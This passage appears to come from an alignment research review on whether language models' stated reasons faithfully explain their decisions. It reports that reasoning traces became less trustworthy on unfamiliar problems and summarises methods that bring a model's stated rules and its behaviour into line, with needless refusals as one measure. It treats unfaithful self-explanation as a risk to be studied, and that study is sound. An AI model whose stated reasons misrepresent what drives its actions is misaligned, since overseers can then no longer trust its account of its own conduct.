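The models were tiny and the problems artificial, and an invalid trace doesn't rule out sound computation inside the model. But traces became less trustworthy as problems moved away from the training data, even though nothing in the training rewarded deception. This is worrying for alignment because reasons about values are supposed to help most in unfamiliar situations, where no program can check whether the stated reason supports the decision.

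The best reply is to measure conduct separately from explanations. The main results in *Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining* are rates of harmful action, so the models did act better, whatever produced their decisions. These rates can't show whether a model acted well for the reasons it gave, which affects how far anyone should trust it in untested situations.

Developers can also train a model so that its behaviour matches its explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model state its rules for handling risky requests, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust either the rules or the behaviour until they match. Adjusting the behaviour made responses follow the stated rules more closely without increasing needless refusals. Adjusting the explanations made the stated rules better predictors of what the model would refuse. A consistent model could still follow bad rules, but its stated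 reasons would at least be useful as a warning.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some evidence that such explanations can stay accurate as a model changes. The researchers trained models to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, while teaching them new answers to nonsense questions about which they could have had no earlier beliefs. The explanations matched the newly learned behaviour, including on nonsense questions outside the training set. However, explaining the effect of a hint is much simpler than explaining a moral decision, and the researchers could directly measure the behaviour being explained.
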